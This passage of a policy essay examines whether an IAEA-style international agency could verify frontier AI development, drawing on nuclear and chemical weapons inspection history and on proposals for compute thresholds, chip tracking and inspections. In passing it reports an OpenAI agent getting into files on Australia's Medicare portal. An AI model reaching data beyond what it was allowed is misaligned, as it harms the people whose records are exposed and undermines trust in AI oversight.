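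In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared nuclear material. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the attacked sites unless it condemned the attacks (Republic World, 2026, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*). The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by then it had not checked Iran's for more than 17 months.

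Iran might also leave the NPT. Legislators introduced a withdrawal bill in the spring of 2026, and members of parliament were still debating the idea in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A parliamentary spokesman, quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, complained that membership had not protected the country from attack. Withdrawal would end Iran's duty under the treaty to accept inspections, so other governments would have even less information for judging its intentions. Before the strikes, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that leaving would increase speculation that Iran had decided to build a bomb, though it would not necessarily mean that it had.

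### South Africa: a state that wanted inspectors to believe it

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the late 1970s and the 1980s. It was outside the NPT, so the IAEA had no right to search for them. The government dismantled the weapons around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991 and gave the agency a list of its nuclear material, but did not disclose that it had built the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence in March 1993 and invited inspectors to examine the old weapons programme.

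The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had not kept any material back. They used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, then compared that with the amount South Africa had declared. The figures did not match at first, and the inspectors needed more records and measurements to resolve the difference. They also visited former weapons buildings, interviewed staff and watched workers fill in the shafts built for nuclear tests. In 1993 the agency reported finding no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

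South Africa's government had already decided to disarm and wanted other countries to believe it, so it gave inspectors far more access than its agreement required. Its promise alone would have been hard to trust after years of secrecy. The inspectors could make that promise credible, but they did not have to force the government to disarm.

### Chemical weapons: stronger powers on paper

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW's designers used the IAEA as a model. The convention bans chemical weapons for everyone, including the great powers. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all members' declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemicals.

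The OPCW's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can ask it to inspect any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But the state can negotiate over what inspectors see, and it may take up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them inside the site.

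No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one risks a retaliatory request, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim they cleared it. Members have preferred to raise their suspicions privately or use milder procedures. The power may still deter some cheating, but without any known use, we can't tell how well it would work against a state determined to resist.

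Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened military strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014. This greatly reduced Syria's arsenal during a civil war, but Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons.

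OPCW investigators confirmed many of these attacks, but at first they had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint team with the UN did, and it blamed Syria's government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, so the members were able to vote in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. After its investigators blamed Syria's air force for attacks carried out in 2017, the members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

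The IAEA had a similar experience with Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. In both cases the government that took power after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 gave inspectors better access than his had.

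Russia itself has been an even harder case. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had already lost its place on the OPCW's Executive Council in a November 2023 election, but it is still a member of the organisation and has not "lost its seat on the OPCW", as Wasil reports. Wasil also notes that the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the alleged violations. Its experts have tested samples at Ukraine's request and found riot-control agents, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, but the tests did not establish who had used them.

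### What this would mean for an "IAEA for AI"

Akash Wasil, who studies AI and national security, thinks the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia show that inspectors give governments valuable information they would struggle to get from another source that others trust. But he argues that enforcement depends on what powerful states want at the time, citing mainly the American exit from the Iran deal and Russia's protection of Syria.

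Wasil thinks an agreement on AI could still be useful despite this. He expects compliance to rise and fall, and he says the agreement should aim to gain time for safety research, not to delay advanced AI forever. An agreement that held for 10 or 30 years could do that even if it later broke down. His argument depends on how long the research would take, which he says nobody knows.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote about the same problem during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he supports such an agency and says it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. He argues that the IAEA largely had the equivalent of both, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, but war still broke out.

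Iran is weaker evidence for Brundage's argument than he suggests. The IAEA had lost much of its access four years before the strikes, and in May 2025 it admitted that it could no longer give a complete account of Iran's nuclear programme. Better access might have made war less likely, and Brundage himself thinks the 2015 deal could have prevented the crisis. Iraq in 2003 fits his argument better, because inspectors had returned, reported no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme and turned out to be right.

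Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, but they cannot easily tell whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. He says even the United States and Israel seemed to disagree on that question. He expects a similar problem with AI. An agency might be able to track the ten largest data centres but find it much harder to learn that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research.

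Governments could also have less time to respond with AI. Brundage says the 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that governments would have time to negotiate if Iran broke the rules. With AI, he thinks the dangerous step might take months, but could conceivably take hours or even seconds. The Board took about three years to find Iran in non-compliance after the 2002 revelations. If AI systems can become dangerous within days, an agency that reports to a board of governments would be too slow, however good its inspectors were.

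### Is detection worth having without enforcement?

Watson, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that the IAEA model had failed. The cases above support his argument, but they leave out most countries. Even Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that safeguards give confidence that countries are not diverting inspected material to weapons. That confidence matters to governments that might otherwise build a bomb because they suspect a neighbour of building one.

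Detection also makes cheating harder. As far as anyone knows, no state has made a bomb from material that IAEA inspectors were monitoring at the time. Iraq spent heavily on secret enrichment, and North Korea had to expel the inspectors before it could use the plutonium they were watching. Building a second, hidden programme takes time and money, and expelling inspectors warns other governments, which got almost four years' notice in North Korea's case. They failed to use it, but without inspectors they would have known less.

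Inspectors' findings may become useful later, when politics changes. The inspections that began in Iran in 2003 helped build the case for sanctions and then for the 2015 deal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Inspectors might have missed the programme too, but the Soviet Union would at least have had to hide it from them.

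Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than many people expected. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. South Africa gave up the weapons it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

The IAEA can take only part of the credit. The United States promised to defend many countries that could have built a bomb, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work. Suppliers restricted exports of sensitive equipment, and bombs were expensive and difficult to make. Many governments that joined the NPT probably did not want nuclear weapons much, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built them. We cannot know how many more countries would have done the same if there had been no inspectors. But most of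 these restraints also depended on knowing what countries were doing, and the United States could put more pressure on an ally when it had evidence. The agency probably did the most good where a government wanted to prove its innocence, or where a stronger one was ready to act on what inspectors found.

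## What would an AI agency built on the IAEA do?

Anyone designing an AI agency has to decide what its rules cover, who has to report, who inspects, and whether to leave governments to act on what inspectors find, as the IAEA does. The published designs range from a body that mainly writes standards to a treaty requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve many training runs in advance.

### Four bodies, one of which might inspect

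Ho and colleagues divide the work among four bodies, three of which would not carry out inspections. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the IPCC does for climate change. But research on the risks of advanced AI was still sparse in 2023, whereas a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that companies serve badly.

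An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers large amounts of compute, but it would depend on companies for access to their models. Researchers can run many tests on a model over the internet, but they need its weights, the numbers that training produces, to study how it works inside. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies guard them closely.

The fourth body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, most resembles the IAEA. It would set safety standards for the most advanced models, help governments apply them, and perhaps check compliance. The lightest check is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Developers might, for example, have to register their large training runs. A stricter organisation would examine each country's laws and sometimes how well its regulator enforces them, as ICAO does in aviation. The strictest would look for large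 data centres and send inspectors into them.

An ICAO-style review could find that a country's regulator was lax, but it would probably miss a single company that broke a good law. Inspectors in data centres might catch that company. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and they do not choose between these methods.

They also leave open who would vote, and whether companies could be members alongside states. A small group of leading AI countries could decide faster, but might find it harder to persuade others to join. The organisation would struggle to settle which systems its rules cover, because leading models soon become outdated and widely available.

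Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could respond to breaches by refusing AI imports from places the organisation has not certified, much as they can close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. This would worry a country whose companies sell AI abroad, but a government building AI for its own army would have much less to lose.

### An "IAEA for AI" backed by an "NPT for AI"

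*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a two-part scheme modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would write standards, monitor compliance and promote the technology's benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. The NPT puts a comparable condition on exports of nuclear material.

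The rules would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. National regulators would do most of the daily work. The agency would check companies and data centres as well as national laws.

Suppose a company in a member country wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the threshold. It plans to use 100,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, training will take about three months. This example is invented, but the steps below follow the most developed version of Belfield's scheme.

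The company applies to its national regulator, not to the international agency. The company must argue that the training run is acceptably safe, as operators do before building a nuclear power station. The application describes what the model will probably be able to do, how the company will test it, and how the company will prevent its theft. Independent assessors comment on the plan, and the run cannot start unless the regulator is satisfied.

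An application could fail on security alone. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of protection for AI models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. A regulator that required that level would have had to reject every applicant.

Once training begins, the data centre regularly reports to auditors how much customers are using its chips, without naming the customers. Auditors can also send a mathematical puzzle to chips chosen at random. An idle chip answers in time, but a busy one may not, so a late answer from a supposedly idle chip could point to a secret training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is busy, but not what it is computing.

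The country's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examines the model during and after training. The regulator then decides whether the company may release the model. If the results are poor, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

The international agency then checks that the company and the regulator met their obligations. Its staff confirm that the company gave notice of the run, shared its risk assessment and let outsiders test the model. Inspectors visit the data centre and check randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield would keep these visits narrow to protect trade secrets. A favourable inspection would show that the selected chips were intact and that the records matched the declared run, but not that the model was safe, because the inspectors would not have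 tested it.

Suppose the inspectors find that someone has disabled the monitoring on several racks of chips. Belfield wants to halt runs that break the rules, and the company might also face penalties. If its government refuses to act, other members can stop selling the country advanced chips. But the company still has its 100,000 chips and needs only three months to finish the run.

Losing access to new chips would hurt later. Belfield argues that countries cannot stockpile chips for long because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. He also discusses chips that would slow down or stop unless another party kept renewing an electronic permit. Withholding the permit would work much faster than a trade ban, but only if manufacturers had built the feature into the chips before the dispute began.

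Belfield's design builds on reporting duties that governments had introduced by 2024. One of them was in an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield expected the agency to be made up of American allies, without China, because of rivalry between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American chip controls, and Western fears of spying.

### A treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence

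The most drastic design is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the risk of AI causing human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed limiting compute by treaty, borrowing from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

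Under the 2025 draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The imagined company's run would be 300 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would face no controls. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using them, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of additional training.

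To get permission for a medium-sized training run, a government would have to show the code and data to a new technical body. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The technical body could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

Governments would also have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

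As training comes to require less compute, developers could build more capable models without exceeding these limits. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² within five years, and its developer would not have to tell anyone about it. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and AI chips, and it bans publishing or teaching the research it prohibits outright. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think a halt would fail without them.

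An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Its decisions to act would need consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. This makes the council more like the UN Security Council than the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members and no vetoes. Scher and colleagues say it emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", but the NPT has no such board. The Executive Council would approve challenge inspections, so on the consensus rule alone either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging the two governments to keep watching each other with satellites and other intelligence.

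The draft also answers Brundage's "last mile" problem, the difficulty of knowing what a government intends. If anyone trains a model beyond the limits without permission, other members may assume the aim is superintelligence. They would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, but could go on to disrupt the project or disable its chips. A dispute process is supposed to prevent unnecessary action.

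The register could make governments reluctant to join because it would list the location of every large group of chips. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. After Iran's accusations against the IAEA, a government might hesitate to give its rivals a list of its data centres.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, and they suggest starting with transparency measures. They also concede that a halt would delay useful AI, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

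| | Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Draft superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | The most advanced models, with no fixed threshold | Training above about 10²⁶ FLOP; exports of the best AI chips | Training above 10²² FLOP, with a ban above 10²⁴; large groups of chips; chip production; some research |
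| Who reports | Undecided; possibly governments or companies | Companies, to their national regulator | Governments, to a technical body |
| Who inspects | Undecided; possibly nobody | National auditors, then the agency | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Who decides | Undecided | The national regulator for each run; member states for chip exports | The United States and China, by consensus |
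| What follows a breach | Possible loss of chips, AI systems or export markets | An order to halt the run; loss of chip imports | A pause order, sanctions, then disruption of the project |

### Do governments agree on the danger?

All three designs assume that governments will see enough danger to accept outside checks. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, doubt this. Unlike Watson, who thinks the IAEA has failed, they call its safeguards extraordinarily successful. But they think the agency was founded under conditions that don't exist for AI.

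After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, everyone knew what nuclear weapons do, and fear of nuclear war helped create both the IAEA and the NPT. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis found no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale. They worried that speculation about extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

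Belfield replies that the leading states already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing each new generation of models will show how serious the threat is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most gave a lower figure, and governments that share the majority's view may not accept the argument.

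How much agreement an agency needs depends on what it would do. The OpenAI agent that got into files on Australia's Medicare portal gave the Australian government a reason to care how foreign companies test their systems, though it did not show that AI might end humanity. Incidents like that could be enough to justify shared testing standards, but they would not persuade many governments to stop AI development for decades.

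### Can inspectors deal with private firms and everyday uses?

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. That makes an agency harder to set up, but inspectors already work in private plants. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its chemical companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station.

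Companies can also oppose inspections. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar trade secrets to protect.

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, thinks the companies also have reasons to cooperate. They already let British and American government institutes test their models, and approval from an international body could help them win trust in other countries. In July 2026 he proposed a small UN unit that would test models at the companies' invitation. The unit could start quickly, but a company that disliked its findings could withdraw the invitation.

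Governments can control who uses a privately owned AI model. Accascina reports that in 2026 the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later it allowed about a hundred American institutions to use the model. European officials complained about depending on American decisions.

AI's many ordinary uses are a harder problem. Afina and Lewis point out that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can find. AI, by contrast, is software that people use throughout society, and anyone can copy a model whose developer has released it. Afina and Lewis would rather regulators approved AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Internationally, they prefer a scientific body like the IPCC or one that regularly updates its rules, like the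 International Telecommunication Union.

Belfield proposes regulating the production of the largest models and leaving most uses alone. He estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them would not affect phones or ordinary computers. The proposal depends on whether inspectors can track chips and tell what they are being used for, a technical question the next section examines.

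A high threshold exempts most users, but it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes cheaper. Scher and colleagues set a much lower one, so their draft covers small data centres and university research. Power-station fuel needs further processing before anyone can use it in a bomb, whereas the same AI model may be able to write a business letter and help with a cyberattack without modification.

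### What would an agency offer in return?

The IAEA originally offered countries help with nuclear technology in exchange for inspections. An AI agency would have less to offer, since companies already sell AI services around the world and give some models away.

Chips are the closest equivalent to reactor technology. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making them are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Scher and colleagues also rely on chips. Under their draft, only members could buy AI chips or run large data centres without facing action from other states.

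This leverage would belong to a few governments, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many countries do not recognise it as a state, so it might be unable to sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States even though Taiwan is outside the NPT.

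An offer of chips would probably persuade countries that import them and have no other source. Among these countries, though, a government that already buys chips freely would see the new conditions as a loss. Belfield expects resentment from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of advanced AI when he wrote. The offer would be least persuasive to the United States, which already has the chips, and China, which is learning to make its own.

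### What researchers take from the comparison

The works that Hatz reviewed raise many of the same objections but reach different conclusions. Many reject copying any single institution and propose combining parts of several. Emery-Xu and colleagues still think AI may need controls as ambitious as the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that the Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

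That warning applies to Belfield's proposal. If an agency of American allies decided who could buy chips, China would see it as an attempt to protect the American lead. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips by proving it followed the rules. But China would have little reason to trust an agency it had no part in running.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where the two technologies differ. She says it gives researchers useful concepts, shows them which policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history but weaker reasons to build an IAEA for AI, because one lesson might be that such an agency would not work.

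Accascina argues more directly for building one. In 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear technology, and an agreement between them seemed impossible, but the IAEA was operating four years later. Neither country, however, had to open its weapons plants to the agency. An AI agency could not exempt the leading powers in this way, because American and Chinese companies build most of the systems it would need to inspect.

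## Could inspectors verify what AI developers are doing?

Inspectors at an American or Chinese AI company would need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but Afina and Lewis object that AI is software.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the objection more precise. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, and experts on both sides could check the result. Nobody has a comparable test that shows in advance whether an AI model will cause harm. Some researchers hope to build one by studying models' inner workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

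Supporters of inspection reply that training a leading model takes chips, buildings and electricity, which are all physical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds two more reasons to regulate compute: governments can restrict who gets the chips, and compute is measurable in number of operations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead, but electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up very little space.

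An agency could check a limit on compute long before it could check a rule that models must be safe. Inspectors can measure the size of a training run by counting its operations, but size is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

### What inspectors could count

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and it has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Finding where the chips are is harder. Epoch located data centres holding only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

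Chips are easier to track from the factory because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

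In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching the world for hidden data centres. This would work best for new chips. To find the millions already sold, inspectors would have to use company declarations, sales records and visits. Ansari also warns that chip production may not stay this concentrated for long.

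### Which IAEA tools carry over?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. The agency checks its sources of information against each other, so a state that lies has to keep its story consistent across all of them. Krawec thinks an AI agency should copy this practice, but notes that many of the individual tools depend on measuring nuclear material.

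The IAEA's open-source database collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results. Krawec rates a similar database for AI development as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. But it would contain only information that was already public.

The IAEA also lets states volunteer information beyond what they must report, such as extra details about uranium exports. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, documents describing a model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec gives this a medium rating because companies could easily report more, but only if they were willing.

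Krawec gives her lowest rating to a hardware inventory, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that plants send to the IAEA. A data centre would list its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Her doubt is political, because no body has the power to demand such a list. If governments created an AI agency with that power, the inventory would be one of its easier jobs, because inspectors can count chips.

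The table adds five IAEA methods to the three that Krawec rates. Baker and colleagues discuss cameras, design checks, satellite images and compute accounting. Dust sampling most clearly fails for AI, because training a forbidden model leaves no residue on the chip.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | A record of model releases, research and chip shipments | Yes; Krawec rates it high |
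| Voluntary reports | Extra disclosures by companies | With changes, since companies would report instead of states; medium |
| Inventory of material | A list of hardware in each data centre | Only if an agency can demand it; low |
| Cameras and seals | Cameras in data centres and tamper-evident server cases | Yes, for guarding chips; they don't show what the chips compute |
| Checks on a plant's design | Visits during construction to look for hidden rooms | Yes, with little change |
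| Satellite images | Searches for large cooling systems | Yes, for large sites |
| Accounting for nuclear material | Accounting for compute | With major changes, because finished computation leaves nothing to weigh |
| Dust samples | None | No |

### Accounting for compute

Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare all their large computing jobs in confidence. Inspectors would then check that the jobs took place as described and that they explain nearly everything the chips did. The sum resembles the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material:

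*unexplained compute = work the chips did − declared work that inspectors have verified*

In a hypothetical data centre, 50,000 chips run for 100 days, or 5 million chip-days, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. If inspectors can verify 90% of the work, 500,000 chip-days remain unexplained. That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ but 17 times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could therefore enforce Belfield's limit at this site but not the stricter one.

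The accounts also have to be complete. A company could declare a job falsely, or declare a job that breaks the rules accurately and hope nobody notices. It could also run a secret job in a known data centre, or use a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a company that cheats will choose whichever of these methods the agency checks least well, so good monitoring of known sites cannot make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

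### How ready are the methods?

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* groups ten methods by what they require. Satellites and other intelligence sources need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, inspections need its approval, and some newer methods need rules about the chips. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware methods, mostly by whether working versions existed. The table combines some of those ratings with ratings from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart.

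| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term; needs engineering but no basic research |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large site is busy | Usable now for rough checks; identifying AI work needs more development |
| Records of chip activity | How much work the chips did, and of what kind | Cloud billing records usable now; secure records need research |
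| Re-running part of a training run | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether insiders know of a violation | Usable now, but with unclear reliability |

**Chip registries.** A registry would identify each chip and record its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. To help confirm a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a coded question and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to answer from somewhere else.

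**On-site inspection.** Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that nobody removes the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. But visits take a lot of staff time, and inspectors cannot tell by looking at chips what they computed last month.

A power meter can show that a data centre is working hard, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Researchers are testing whether finer measurements can tell such uses apart. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded it doing permitted work. A program then flagged anything that looked different. The program caught almost all the hidden training, even when the training alternated with permitted work, and raised few false alarms.

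Kimpson used a single chip and a very small model, so the method may not work as well in a real data centre. It also depends on the operator running only permitted work while the inspector makes the first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during that time, the program can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss later training without giving the inspector any sign of a problem.

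**Records of chip activity.** To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. An inspector who did not trust the company would want records from the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner might be able to alter them. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of a certified Intel chip. Replacing insecure AI chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

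Inspectors could attach separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, then compare the sample with the job the company declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only an outline design for one such device.

An inspector could check a developer's account of how a model was trained by repeating part of the training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. The inspector could choose two consecutive copies at random, start from the earlier one, repeat the declared steps with the same data, and see whether the result roughly matches the later one. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, and the developer can't predict which part the inspector will choose.

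The developer would have to reveal its data, code and model to the computers doing the check. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computing centre that both sides help to guard, where the inspectors would supply and protect the machines and the developer would control what information left the building. Nobody has built a centre for this purpose. Developers might also be able to forge saved copies of a model that pass a simple test, so researchers still need to find better tests.

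Large AI projects involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini credits 1,254, and neither list is likely to include everyone who helped. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Whistleblowers could expose violations even if every technical method failed, much as an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear sites.

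A government could guard against whistleblowing by giving secret work to a few loyal people and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowing to become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the engineering, since fewer employees would know what was happening.

The methods inspectors could use today are better at finding chips than at showing what the chips are doing. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. An agency that started work now might not have them until the early or mid-2030s.

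Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a crude solution for the years in between. If inspectors cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they are off. Checking that a chip is off is technically much easier than working out what it is computing. But the rule could leave companies with billions of dollars' worth of idle equipment, so governments would have to be very worried before they agreed to it.

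### A target that keeps shrinking

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using chips that deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run takes

*10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days*

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Two years later, another company can reach the same capability with one-ninth of the compute, or about 3,200 chips for 100 days. The table extends this illustration to four years and prices the chips at $30,000 each.

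| | Compute for the same capability | Chips needed for 100 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $870 million |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | $96 million |
| In four years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 360 | $11 million |

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only the first run. To keep up, the agency would have to cut the threshold to about a ninth of its level every two years and inspect many more organisations. The IAEA does not face this problem because nobody expects the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb to fall that quickly.

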